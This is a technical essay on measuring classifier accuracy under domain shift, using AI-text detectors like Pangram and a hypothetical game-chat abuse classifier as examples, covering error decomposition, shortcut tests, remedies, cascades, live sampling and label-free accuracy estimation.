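GPTZero missed all the machine-written text under the strictest of these caps, a false positive rate below 0.5%. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing. Its AUROC was still at least 0.96 in every genre. The RoBERTa detector was trained on the output of a model released in 2019, so its failure is not evidence against RoBERTa as an encoder. The RoBERTa detectors newly trained by Shen and colleagues did very well in distribution.

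Pangram's result is impressive, but the researchers set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the errors. The threshold that maximised Pangram's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels, so somebody with a new kind of text would not know what threshold to use.

The results at a fixed threshold address much of that objection. At 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI-written ones, depending on which language model wrote them. OriginalityAI missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages at the same threshold, although its AUROC for that model was at least 0.984 in every genre. It usually scored AI-written passages higher than human ones, but many of the AI-written passages still scored below 0.5.

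Finding no false positives in 1,992 passages implies an upper limit of about 0.15% on the false positive rate, which supports a cap of 0.5% for texts like these. The sample is too small to support the study's strictest cap, 0.01%, because a single passage is 0.05% of the total. Half of the human passages are excerpts from old novels, averaging nearly 1,000 words. Pangram's false positive rate was 2.5% on restaurant reviews under 50 words, though there were only about 30 of these reviews.

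### What an accuracy figure implies about one document

By late 2026, people were using Pangram to accuse individual authors. *Pangram is not an oracle*, by the linguist Emily Bender (2026), responds to one such accusation, that a language model had written a prize-winning short story. Bender's wider concern is racism and the impossible standards of proof that Black authors in particular have to meet, but the article is mainly about evaluation and what a tool's "accuracy" means for its output on a given text.

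Bender objects that Pangram's published case studies each report only one kind of error. One gives an accuracy of 99.8% on 1,000 texts from a Gemini model, but a program that called everything AI-written would have scored 100%. Another reports no false positives among 25,996 student essays, which a program that called everything human-written would match. The criticism of each study is fair. But if both studies used the same version of Pangram and the same threshold, together they cover both kinds of error, though on different kinds of text.

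Bender also considers the perfect result on the essays suspect, because perfect scores often mean that test data has reached the training set. The score alone is weak evidence of such contamination. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) gives the company's claimed error rates as 0.0041% for false accusations and 0.34% for missed AI text. At a false accusation rate of 0.0041%, a test of 25,996 essays would produce about one false positive on average, and none about a third of the time. Contamination would also produce zero false positives, so settling the question would require knowing whether the essays were in the training data.

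The probability that a flagged document is AI-written depends on how likely AI authorship was before the test and on the detector's error rates on that kind of text. The table shows this probability, assuming that the detector catches 99.66% of AI-written texts, as Pangram claims.

| Chance of AI authorship before the test | False positive rate of 0.0041% | 0.24% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 81% | 50% |
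| 10% | Over 99.9% | 98% | 92% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

If the company's false positive rate holds for the kind of text being checked, a flag is strong evidence at almost any base rate of AI use. If the false positive rate for that kind of text is 1% and few writers use AI, half the accusations could be false. An average over student essays and product reviews cannot show which case applies to literary fiction.

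Tests on other domains have so far favoured Pangram. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, ran the detector on 1,226 passages written on the forum LessWrong before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to trigger it. Pangram flagged none of them. The table's 0.24% is the upper limit on the error rate for a test of that size with no errors. *Scanning for Pangram errors* reports a similar result for stories published on a fiction website before the release of ChatGPT, and also examines whether Pangram has memorised texts. Memorisation is a concern for such tests because old public texts are the easiest human writing to collect for both training and testing.

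The share of flags that are false depends on the base rate, as LessWrong posts show. In 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of a sample of posts by new users and 6% of a sample by established users. With a false positive rate of 0.24%, fewer than one in a thousand of the flags on new users would be false, compared with about one in 26 for established users. Both estimates depend on people still writing as they did before 2020.

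A low error rate on whole documents may also not hold for parts of them. Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports getting Pangram to label AI-written passages fully human by placing them in human text, and human passages fully AI-written by doing the reverse. The two published error rates do not cover such mixtures. They also do not settle what should count as AI-written. Ronacher says that people who use a language model as a writing assistant may find their posts labelled 100% AI, even though they don't feel that the posts are. Before acting on a flag, an editor therefore needs to know whether the rule forbids all such help or only text that a model wrote from scratch.

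## Finding out why the score fell and what raises it

The company's classifier is 95% accurate on news comments and 70% accurate on game chat. Chat may be harder to classify, or its labels may follow a different rule. The threshold may be wrong for chat, or the classifier may rely on shortcuts. The company should find out which of these caused the drop before it tries to fix it, because changing the threshold costs almost nothing compared with building a new training set.

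### Harder texts

Researchers can check how difficult the test is with a target-trained reference, a classifier of the same design that is trained on labelled texts from the new domain and scored on the same test. Suppose the company labels more chat, from matches outside the test, and trains a second classifier on it. If that classifier gets only 82% of the 2,000 test lines right, the company shouldn't expect 95% from the one trained on news.

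Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, turn the comparison into an exact sum. Let $A_{ST}$ be the score of a classifier trained on the source domain and tested on the target domain, and define $A_{SS}$ and $A_{TT}$ in the same way. Then

$$\underbrace{A_{SS} - A_{ST}}_{\text{transfer gap}} = \underbrace{(A_{SS} - A_{TT})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{TT} - A_{ST})}_{\text{target drop}}$$

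The target drop is the number of points a classifier loses because it was trained on another domain. The company's 25-point gap consists of 13 points from difficulty and a target drop of 12 points.

Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven language tasks and 21 models. Large transfer gaps often came from a move to a harder domain. In many shifts, only the transfer gap or only the target drop was positive, so a team that looked at just one of them could draw the wrong conclusion.

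### PAN CLEF and COLING

Tests on two benchmarks for AI-written text show how wrong that conclusion can be. The human texts in PAN CLEF come largely from fiction, while those in COLING come from places such as Wikipedia and Reddit. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* trained four standard kinds of classifier on each benchmark and tested them on both. The classifiers used 30 measurable features, such as the number of paragraphs.

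After training on PAN CLEF, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had an F1 of 96.9% on that benchmark and 67.2% on COLING. After training on COLING, it scored 78.5% there and 78.6% on PAN CLEF, so its score did not drop. But 78.6% is still 18 points below what XGBoost scored on PAN CLEF when it was trained on that benchmark.

| F1, in points | PAN CLEF to COLING: transfer gap | Target drop | COLING to PAN CLEF: transfer gap | Target drop |
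|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 29.7 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 18.4 |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 15.9 |
| Support vector classifier | 20.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 | 19.3 |
| Logistic regression | 19.0 | −1.0 | −7.3 | 12.6 |

COLING is by far the better training set when judged by transfer gaps, but the worse one for all four classifiers when judged by target drops. The two measures agree when averaged over both directions (14.8 points for XGBoost), because the difference in difficulty between the datasets is added in one direction and subtracted in the other.

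The small target drops on COLING also need careful interpretation. About 63% of the texts in the study's error analysis are AI-written, so a program that flagged every text as AI-written would have an F1 of about 77%. The best classifier trained on COLING has an F1 of 80%, and it wrongly flags 74% of the human texts. The support vector classifier from PAN CLEF may match its reference on COLING mainly because neither has learned much about COLING.

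### A different labelling rule

If the test labels come from someone else's dataset, the company should relabel a random sample under its own rule and rescore the classifier on the new labels before trusting the reference. A reference trained and tested on the wrong labels measures performance on the wrong task.

The company's chat labels follow the game's rule, but the classifier learned the news site's rule, under which all swearing counts as abuse. To see how much this matters, labellers can apply the news site's rule to the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 60 of the 200 harmless lines it flagged contain swearing aimed at nobody. Flagging those lines was correct under the news site's rule, but it lowered accuracy on the 2,000 lines by 3 percentage points. New labels, or a prompt that contains the game's rule, would address such mistakes, but more training on the old labels would not.

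### A misplaced threshold

Here the company keeps the classifier and changes only the threshold. It should choose the new threshold on half of the matches and measure accuracy on the other half, then swap the halves, because accuracy is slightly inflated on the lines used to choose the threshold. Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%.

| Tested on game chat, except the first row | Accuracy | Difference from the row above |
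|---|---|---|
| News classifier on news comments | 95% | |
| Target-trained reference | 82% | 13 points, harder texts |
| News classifier, threshold reset | 76% | 6 points, what the classifier learned |
| News classifier as launched | 70% | 6 points, the threshold |

So half of the drop on the target data is easy to repair. The other 6 points remain because the classifier scores some harmless lines higher than some abusive ones, and no single threshold can correct that.

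An accuracy of 76% on a half-abusive sample is a poor guide to performance in live chat, though. The classifier could now be catching 80% of abuse and flagging 28% of harmless lines, or catching 57% and flagging 5%. With abuse in 0.5% of live lines, precision would be 1.4% in the first case and 5.4% in the second, compared with 1.5% before the change. The company can reset the threshold for accuracy to diagnose the drop, but it should choose the launch threshold by weighing the harm done by missed abuse against the harm done by false flags.

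### Shortcuts

Small edits to test texts can show what a classifier relies on. Some edits change the right label and others leave it alone.

| Edit | Before | After | Right label under the game's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target | "you are such an idiot" | "I am such an idiot" | Changes to harmless |
| Remove the swear word, keep the insult | "you are a damn waste of a slot" | "you are a waste of a slot" | Stays abusive |
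| Add capitals | "nice shot" | "NICE SHOT" | Stays harmless |

Both kinds of edit became standard research tools in 2020. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which people who know a dataset well make small changes to its test examples by hand, usually to change the correct label. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did markedly worse on the edited examples than on the originals. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method based on software testing. Its users write simple cases that any working model should get right, edits that should not change the answer, and edits that should move it in a known direction. They can use templates to produce hundreds of examples of each. The tests exposed failures in commercial sentiment classifiers that had done well on benchmarks.

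For edits that change the label, the useful score is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both versions right. A classifier that ignores the edit gives both versions the same label, so it is right about exactly one of them. Its score on pairs is zero, but its accuracy is 50%, which might look like partial success.

Language models can now edit whole test sets. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used one to rewrite a test set of news articles in the style of social media posts. Each post has the same topic label as its original, so any difference in accuracy should come from style. A team that copies the method should read a sample of the rewritten texts, because a rewrite that loses the meaning may also change the right label.

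Masking helps when the team already suspects that the classifier relies on a particular feature. The company could replace every swear word with a neutral marker and count how many predictions change. It should also mask the same number of random words, because masking any words may confuse the classifier. A small effect does not rule out the suspected feature, because other features may carry the same information, as they seemed to for the shortcuts that Fomin deleted.

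*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* used SHAP, which divides a single prediction into contributions from each feature, to find features that might explain the errors. On COLING, the number of paragraphs contributed most. The median was one paragraph for AI texts the classifier correctly flagged, 17 for human texts it correctly passed, and one for human texts it wrongly flagged. This is strong evidence that the classifier uses formatting as a shortcut. Removing the paragraph breaks from human texts and scoring them again would test this directly.

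Edited examples can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it causes errors in use. Calderon and colleagues found that test sets built to be hard tend to exaggerate how poorly models perform under natural changes of domain. If the company's classifier fails on insults without swear words, the company still has to count such insults in its ordinary chat sample to learn how much of the 6-point drop they explain.

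### When the accounting misleads

The 82% depends on the reference's design and on how much chat it was trained on. Abuse is rare in chat, so the company probably has far fewer abusive chat lines than abusive news comments to train on. With more data the reference might reach 86%, and the split would become 9 points of difficulty and a target drop of 16 points. A better design might also raise the score. The study's best classifier on the COLING benchmark came seventh in that benchmark's competition, so other systems had shown that higher scores were possible. Difficulty in this sense therefore depends on the type of classifier as well as on the texts.

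The reference score can also be too high. The reference classifier learns from the same game that supplies the test, so it can use shortcuts that work in that game, such as the name of a player whom everybody insults. Some of the 12 points would then come from those shortcuts rather than from a skill that the news classifier lacks.

Random labelling errors in the chat sample lower every classifier's score on chat, including the reference's, so they mostly look like difficulty. If the chat sample was labelled under a different rule, the effect looks like failed transfer, because the reference learns the new rule from its training labels and the classifier being tested does not.

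The causes also overlap. A higher threshold might stop the classifier from flagging some of the 60 lines with swearing aimed at nobody, so the company cannot simply subtract 3 points for the rule and 6 for the threshold. Whichever repair it tries first will seem to account for more of the drop. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the even split of 6 and 6 could easily be 4 and 8.

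*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop with another method, which needs labelled test data from the new domain but no reference. The method trains a second classifier to tell the two domains apart. Examples that this second classifier cannot place with confidence are common to both domains, and the main classifier's errors on them can separate three causes of the drop.

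| Cause of the drop | How to measure it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hard but familiar examples have become more common | Error on source examples common to both domains, minus error on all source examples | Give such examples more weight in training |
| The same example now tends to have a different label | Error on common examples with target labels, minus error with source labels | Collect new labels, or give the classifier more context |
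| Examples are unfamiliar | Error on all target examples, minus error on the common ones | Collect and label unfamiliar examples |

Cai and colleagues tested this on census records and satellite images, and they warn that the boundary between the familiar and unfamiliar parts is somewhat arbitrary. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which develops a related method, suggests applying it to text through vectors or interpretable concepts, but says that using it directly on text needs more work. The company would also have trouble because news comments and chat lines differ so much in length that few texts would count as common to both, and the estimates would rest on those few.

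### Remedies that need no data from the new domain

Many training methods are meant to make classifiers robust without labels from the new domain. Fomin tried seven on the probes for malicious prompts, six with Llama 3.1 8B and one with Gemma 3 27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall accuracy on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
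| Give every dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Give every category of prompt equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the shortcut features | +0.7 |

A small average change in accuracy can hide large changes on individual datasets. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on one dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4. Testing on only the first would have made the method look very effective. Fomin suggests that the method fails on average because the directions that identify a dataset also carry some of the information about malice.

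Yuan and colleagues found much the same in 2023 when they tested five methods on BOSS. The table shows their results for each task, averaged over the three out-of-domain sets.

| Training method | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| Random word edits to training texts | 56.7% | – |
| Small disturbances to the text vectors | 57.5% | 64.6% |
| More weight on hard examples | 57.7% | 62.6% |
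| Less certain training labels | 56.6% | 62.8% |
| An ensemble meant to avoid known biases | 53.4% | 57.8% |

The table omits the toxicity result for random word edits because its published scores match those for ordinary fine-tuning to two decimal places on all four datasets, which looks like a copying error. The largest gain in the table is 1.2 points, all from one dataset of comments that a program had altered to make a model fail.

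Other kinds of ensemble may do better. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* combined its four classifiers and tested them on a third benchmark. The ensemble trained on PAN CLEF had an average F1 of 94.6%, compared with 64.0% for the single classifier that had done best on PAN CLEF. The gain is large, but the study compares the ensemble only with that one member. If another member transferred well by itself, much of the gain may come from no longer relying on a classifier that transferred badly.

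Remedies aimed at a known cause have worked better. Two of them nearly eliminated the Gemini probes' failure on long prompts. Correcting the company's threshold, which addresses one measured fault, recovers 6 points.

### More sources and larger models

A classifier trained on many sources should depend less on the quirks of any one. Shen and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of their four benchmarks for AI-written text in turn and training on the other three.

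| AUROC on the benchmark left out | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other benchmark, average | 0.958 | 0.563 | 0.808 | 0.789 |
| One other benchmark, best choice | 0.995 | 0.605 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| Three others pooled | 0.997 | 0.610 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| Trained on the benchmark itself | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.976 |

The pooled detector scored higher than the average single-source detector every time. On FAID it scored lower than the best single-source detector, but a team without FAID's labels could not have known which source that was. On MAGE it was only a little better than guessing. Pooling is therefore a sensible default, but only a weak remedy for the fall in score. These figures come from the best of three pooling set-ups, which used the larger encoder. Some of the single-source detectors used a smaller one, so part of the advantage may come from encoder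 size.

Calderon and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models scored higher both inside and outside their training domain and had a smaller gap between the two scores, especially in classification. More training data from the same source also raised both scores but could slightly widen the gap. A team should therefore judge a remedy by the out-of-domain score rather than the gap, which can grow even when both scores improve.

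### Labelled texts from the new domain

The largest gains come from training on labeled texts from the new domain. For the FAID benchmark, Shen and colleagues trained a detector to sort texts into human, AI-written and mixed. It was 93.7% accurate on theses and paper abstracts, the kinds of text it was trained on. On English-test essays, its accuracy was 72.7%, which rose to 91.5% after further fine-tuning on the validation set that comes with the essays. When the essays also came from unfamiliar language models, fine-tuning in the same way raised accuracy from 67.7% to 88.2%. Shen and colleagues describe the extra tuning as small but don't give the size of the validation set, so a company can't use the result to work out how many texts to label.

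Shen and colleagues also tried to adapt a detector with only ten labelled texts per class. Ordinary fine-tuning on so few would probably fit their accidents, so the researchers trained the detector to adapt:

1. Freeze the detector's weights and add small adjustable matrices, about 0.7% of the model's size.
2. Pick a training domain, take ten labelled texts per class from it, and adjust the matrices in three small steps.
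3. Measure the adjusted detector's loss on other texts from that domain, and move the starting values of the matrices in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times with different training domains.
5. For a new domain, start from the values found in this way and take three steps on its own ten texts per class.

They then combined the original detector's score $p_o$ with the adapted detector's score $p_a$:

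$$p = w\,p_o + (1-w)\,p_a \qquad w = 2\,|p_o - 0.5|$$

The weight w is near 1 when the original detector is confident and near 0 when it is unsure. The table shows the share of AI-written texts caught at a false positive rate of 1%, for the ten MAGE domains, each left out in turn, and for HC3, a set of answers by people and ChatGPT.

| Detector | MAGE | HC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8% | 89.6% |
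| Adapted | 62.5% | 86.0% |
| Combined | 69.0% | 92.1% |

Adaptation helped on MAGE and hurt on HC3, where the rate in one domain fell from 88.8% to 64.2%. The number of labelled texts hardly mattered, since the rate on HC3 stayed between 86% and 88% with 5, 10, 20 or 50 per class. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the practice on other domains. A run with no labelled texts would show whether they contribute anything.

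The combined score improves the order of texts near the top, which raises the result at 1% false positives, but users would need a new threshold to benefit. If the original detector gives a human text 0.95, w is 0.9 and the combined score is at least 0.855, whatever the adapted detector's score. With a threshold of 0.5, the combination would therefore still flag the 60% of human texts in the MAGE test that the original detector scored at 0.95 or higher. The researchers also chose this formula after comparing several on the same test domains, and they ran each experiment with one seed.

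For the company, the evidence favours labelling a few hundred or a few thousand chat lines and fine-tuning the classifier on them in the usual way. The 82% reference score is a rough guide to the result, although a classifier trained on both news and chat may do better than one trained on chat alone.

### Prompted classifiers and rewritten texts

A prompted classifier isn't fine-tuned on a particular source, so it has no such source to depend on, and its developers can write the new domain's rule into the prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did better in the domain they were trained on, while language models given a few examples often did better in other domains. The examples could still make a model depend on their domain, but less than fine-tuning did.

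In the BOSS toxicity results, a fine-tuned model scored 88.6% on held-out news-site comments, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.1%. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the fine-tuned model on two of the three other sets, with 80.6% against 50.7% on the altered comments and 72.8% against 65.7% on texts written by GPT-3. It scored lower on tweets with implicit hate, with 52.7% against 62.3%. Yuan and colleagues warn that a language model's pre-training data may have included such public test sets, so only texts written after pre-training are certain to be new to it.

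Later results suggest that the size of the prompted model matters a lot. Kramár and colleagues prompted three Gemini 2.5 models to find requests for help with cyberattacks inside very long prompts. Flash missed 6% of them and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%, so the change in length still hurt the smaller model even though it had not been trained on a dataset for this task. In Fomin's test, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 68% of indirect prompt injections from datasets it had not been trained on. The best usable prompt for the same model caught 46%, with about as many false positives.

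A team that cannot retrain its classifier can change the texts instead. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite each incoming text several times to resemble the classifier's training texts, then combined the classifier's predictions for the original and rewritten versions. This raised the out-of-domain accuracy of a BERT classifier by 7.2 points for toxicity, 5.1 for sentiment and 1.2 for news topics. Randomly inserting or replacing words instead lowered accuracy slightly. The toxicity gain was larger than that of any training method tested on BOSS with the same test sets. However, a language model that can rewrite a comment might also be able to classify it, and one that softens an insult while rewriting it could hide the abuse.

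### Passing uncertain texts to a larger model

Running a large language model on every message is expensive. A cascade uses it only where a cheap classifier is unsure. With a cheap score s and two thresholds, the rule is

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{negative} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the larger model's answer} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{positive} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, where the probe passes some prompts on to Flash. The weighted test error was 2.6% for the probe alone and 2.0% for Flash alone. The cascade's error was lowest, and below both, when it passed on about 8% of prompts, and it rose when more were passed on. The cascade matched Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost when it passed on fewer prompts. Combining the two can reduce error because they make different mistakes.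 For example, Flash flagged fewer harmless prompts among ordinary short ones, while the probe missed fewer long attacks. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

A cascade depends on the smaller classifier giving uncertain scores when it is wrong, and a change of domain can destroy that. The detector in the MAGE test gave scores close to 0 or 1 even when it was wrong, so a cascade that passed on only scores between 0.05 and 0.95 would have sent 0.6% of the texts to the larger model and left nearly all the mistakes uncorrected. The same problem affects O'Brien and colleagues' variant, which saves 58% of the rewriting by rewriting only texts with uncertain scores. Before building a cascade, the company should check on labelled chat what share of the classifier's mistakes falls between the two thresholds.

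### An adapted domain is no longer unseen

Once a remedy has learned from the new domain, a later test there no longer measures how the classifier handles unfamiliar text. The detector scored 91.5% on essays after training on essays from the same collection, so that score is in-distribution. It is a fair estimate for more essays of that kind, but it does not show how the detector would handle cover letters, for example. The first score, 72.7%, is still the better guide to how the detector will do on the next unfamiliar kind of text.

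If the company uses its chat lines for fine-tuning, in a prompt or to set the thresholds of a cascade, they can no longer serve as an unseen test. It should therefore adapt on some matches, test on others and report the result as a score for this game only. If it plans to adapt the classifier to each new game, it can test that whole procedure by adapting to one left-out game at a time, with only as many labelled lines as it could realistically get, and scoring the result on other matches from that game.

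## Checking the classifier while it is in use

The company's 2,000 labelled lines come from past chat. The team needs live messages to learn how much abuse players will write next month, which insults the next update will bring, and what the company's own software does to a message before it reaches the classifier.

### A trial run

In a trial run, the classifier scores live messages, but nobody acts on the scores and moderators work without seeing them. If the classifier deleted messages from the first day, players would soon spell their insults differently, and if moderators saw its flags, they might be more inclined to agree with them. The team would then be testing the classifier on chat and labels that it had already changed.

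The scores are useful even before anyone labels a message. If the error rates match those in the test and 0.5% of live messages are abusive, the classifier should flag about 20.2% of live messages. If it flags 30%, it must be flagging about 30% of the harmless ones, because abuse makes up only 0.5% of the total. The cause could be a simple fault, such as player names left at the start of every line.

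A study of university applications comes close to a trial run, although the researchers scored the essays afterwards. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on the essays of 7,462 applicants to a master's program whose admissions office used no detectors. People almost certainly wrote the essays from before ChatGPT, so any flag on those was a false positive. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of these earlier applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The researchers could not measure misses because they did not know which later applicants had used AI.

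Text processing also affected the labels. Converting the applicants' files had left formatting marks, headers and essay questions in the text. Removing them changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI-written to not AI-written. A test on clean text would have missed this problem. The program also changed its admissions process after seeing early results, so Isley and colleagues left that year's decisions out of their analysis.

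### Random samples and rare abuse

To measure errors, the team has to label live messages. At a base rate of 0.5%, 1,000 random messages contain about five abusive ones, though the number could easily be anywhere from one to ten. If the classifier flags three out of five, its true positive rate could be anything from 15% to 95%. Measuring that rate to within 10 points takes about 92 abusive messages, which means labelling about 18,000 random ones. The false positive rate is much easier to measure because nearly all of the 1,000 messages are harmless, which is enough to estimate it to within about 2.5 points.

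Labelling only the flagged messages takes less work, and moderators may be reading those anyway. But this measures precision and doesn't show how much abuse the classifier misses. At the error rates from the test, the classifier catches 300 of the 500 abusive messages in every 100,000. Suppose a new insult spreads and adds 1,000 abusive messages that the classifier doesn't recognise. The flags stay the same and reviewers still find that 1.5% of them are right, but the true positive rate has fallen from 60% to 20%.

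### A sample stratified by score

A stratified sample includes messages from the whole range of scores, but more from the ranges where abuse is common. The team sorts the live messages into groups by score and labels a random sample from each. If group h has $N_h$ messages and the team labels $n_h$ of them, each labelled message stands for $N_h/n_h$ messages. With $k_h$ abusive messages among those labelled, the estimated total is

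$$\hat{T} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\, k_h$$

Here is how this could look for 100,000 of the company's messages, with a threshold of 0.5 and 2,000 labels.

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Abusive among those labelled | Weight | Estimated abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 2,200 | 440 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 18,000 | 600 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 16,200 | 324 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
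| Below 0.1 | 63,600 | 636 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 38 | | 500 |

The top two groups contain the 20,200 flagged messages, an estimated 300 of them abusive. Precision is 300 out of 20,200, or 1.5%, and recall (the true positive rate) is 300 out of 500, or 60%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a precision of 3.4% and a recall of 92%, because the sample contains far too many high-scoring messages. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which is about image classifiers, describes both versions and uses the unweighted one. The unweighted version may be good enough for comparing classifiers, but it does not estimate their error rates in use.

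In this example, stratifying narrows the margin of error for precision to about 0.7 points, from about 1.2 with 2,000 random messages. It doesn't narrow the margin for recall, which is about plus or minus 30 points with both kinds of sample. The estimate of missed abuse is based on three messages. If the labellers had found two abusive messages in the bottom group instead of one, the estimated recall would be 50%, and if they had found none, it would be 75%.

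The gain is small because this classifier gives low scores to so much abuse. With a better classifier, most of the missed abuse would lie just below the threshold, where we could measure it well with a few hundred labels. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, found that stratified sampling reduced the variance of accuracy estimates by more than 65% in several cases. For rare classes, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses importance sampling, a related method that gives each item its own chance of selection.

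The company could also group the unflagged messages by something other than the classifier's score. Suppose players reported 1,000 of them, and 120 of those are abusive. If the team labels all 1,000, it counts those 120 exactly and has to estimate only the other 80 abusive messages from a sample of the unreported ones. A second classifier or a prompted language model could also pick out suspicious messages for the team to label.

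Because classifiers become less accurate over time, the team should draw a new sample regularly, perhaps every month. It should draw the sample from all messages, including any that the classifier has deleted, and hide the classifier's scores from the labellers.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Regular labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled texts. Three methods are common, and each depends on an assumption that cannot be fully checked without labels.

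The simplest way to estimate accuracy is to average the classifier's confidence, which for two classes is the larger of s(x) and 1 − s(x). An average of 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. This assumes that the classifier is calibrated on the new texts. The detector in the MAGE test was not, so this method would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed fitting a confidence threshold on source data instead. They choose t so that the share of labelled source texts with confidence c(x) below t equals the error rate on those texts. The estimated error on the new texts is the share of them that fall below the same t:

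$$\Pr_S[c(x) < t] = R_S \qquad \hat{R}_T = \Pr_T[c(x) < t]$$

The company's classifier is wrong on 5% of news comments. Suppose its confidence is below t = 0.8 on 5% of those comments and on 12% of the lines in the balanced chat sample. The estimated accuracy on chat is then 88%, while the measured accuracy is 70%. The method doesn't need the confidence values to be correct probabilities, but it assumes that the share of texts below t keeps matching the share of errors. It fails if the classifier makes many more confident mistakes in the new domain.

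The third method compares several classifiers with one another. It builds on the straight line that, on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, often relates accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data. Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when this holds for neural networks, the rates at which pairs of them agree tend to lie on nearly the same line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{out}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{in}) + b$$

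Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team can find a and b from agreement, then apply them to each classifier's accuracy on familiar texts to estimate its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

This assumes that the two lines coincide, which requires the classifiers to make sufficiently different mistakes. If they all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on wrong answers and the estimate will be too high. Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that classifiers fine-tuned from one pre-trained model often agreed too much on unfamiliar data. Starting each classifier's final layer from different random weights solved this, but shuffling the training data or giving each classifier a different part of it did not. The method was unreliable for pre-trained models used without fine-tuning, so it may not suit prompted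 classifiers.

#### Why no method can always work

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. An invented example shows why. A classifier flags every line that contains swearing. In the source data, half the lines are abusive. Swearing occurs in 80% of the abusive lines and 40% of the harmless ones, so the classifier is right 70% of the time. In a new game, the share of lines with swearing falls from 60% to 44%.

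If the drop in swearing is covariate shift, a line with swearing is still as likely to be abusive as before, and accuracy is 71%. If it is label shift, swearing is rarer because only 10% of lines are now abusive, and accuracy is 62%. The unlabelled lines look the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those lines and the source data has to give the same accuracy estimate for both.

All three methods can also miss a failure on a rare class, because they estimate overall accuracy, which rare classes barely affect. If the company's classifier stopped catching any abuse but otherwise behaved as before, its accuracy on live chat would fall only from 79.9% to 79.6%.

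### How well the estimates work on text

Saxena and colleagues compared the three methods on fine-tuned language models. The table shows each estimate's average error as a percentage of the true score.

| Training data and new texts | Agreement | Fitted threshold | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, then its other genres | 0.6% | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| MultiNLI, then SNLI | 2.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
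| SQuAD, then *New York Times* | 1.6% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| SQuAD, then Reddit | 3.6% | 19.1% | 30.9% |
| SQuAD, then Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% | 34.9% |

Agreement did best in this comparison, which used models from several families, but most teams don't have that many classifiers for one task. The natural language inference shifts are also mild, since SNLI and MultiNLI share many annotation artefacts. For question answering, the confidence methods estimated a stricter score than agreement did, so the comparison there is only approximate.

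*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, had less encouraging results. It tested ten methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models, and used a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, to measure how well each method ranked the models on a dataset. On one set of small photographs that a program had corrupted, for example by blurring them, nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7. Under natural shifts, most methods did much worse, and every method failed on some datasets. On the tissue images from a new hospital, where accuracies do not follow a line, agreement scored −0.64, so it tended to rank the better models lower.

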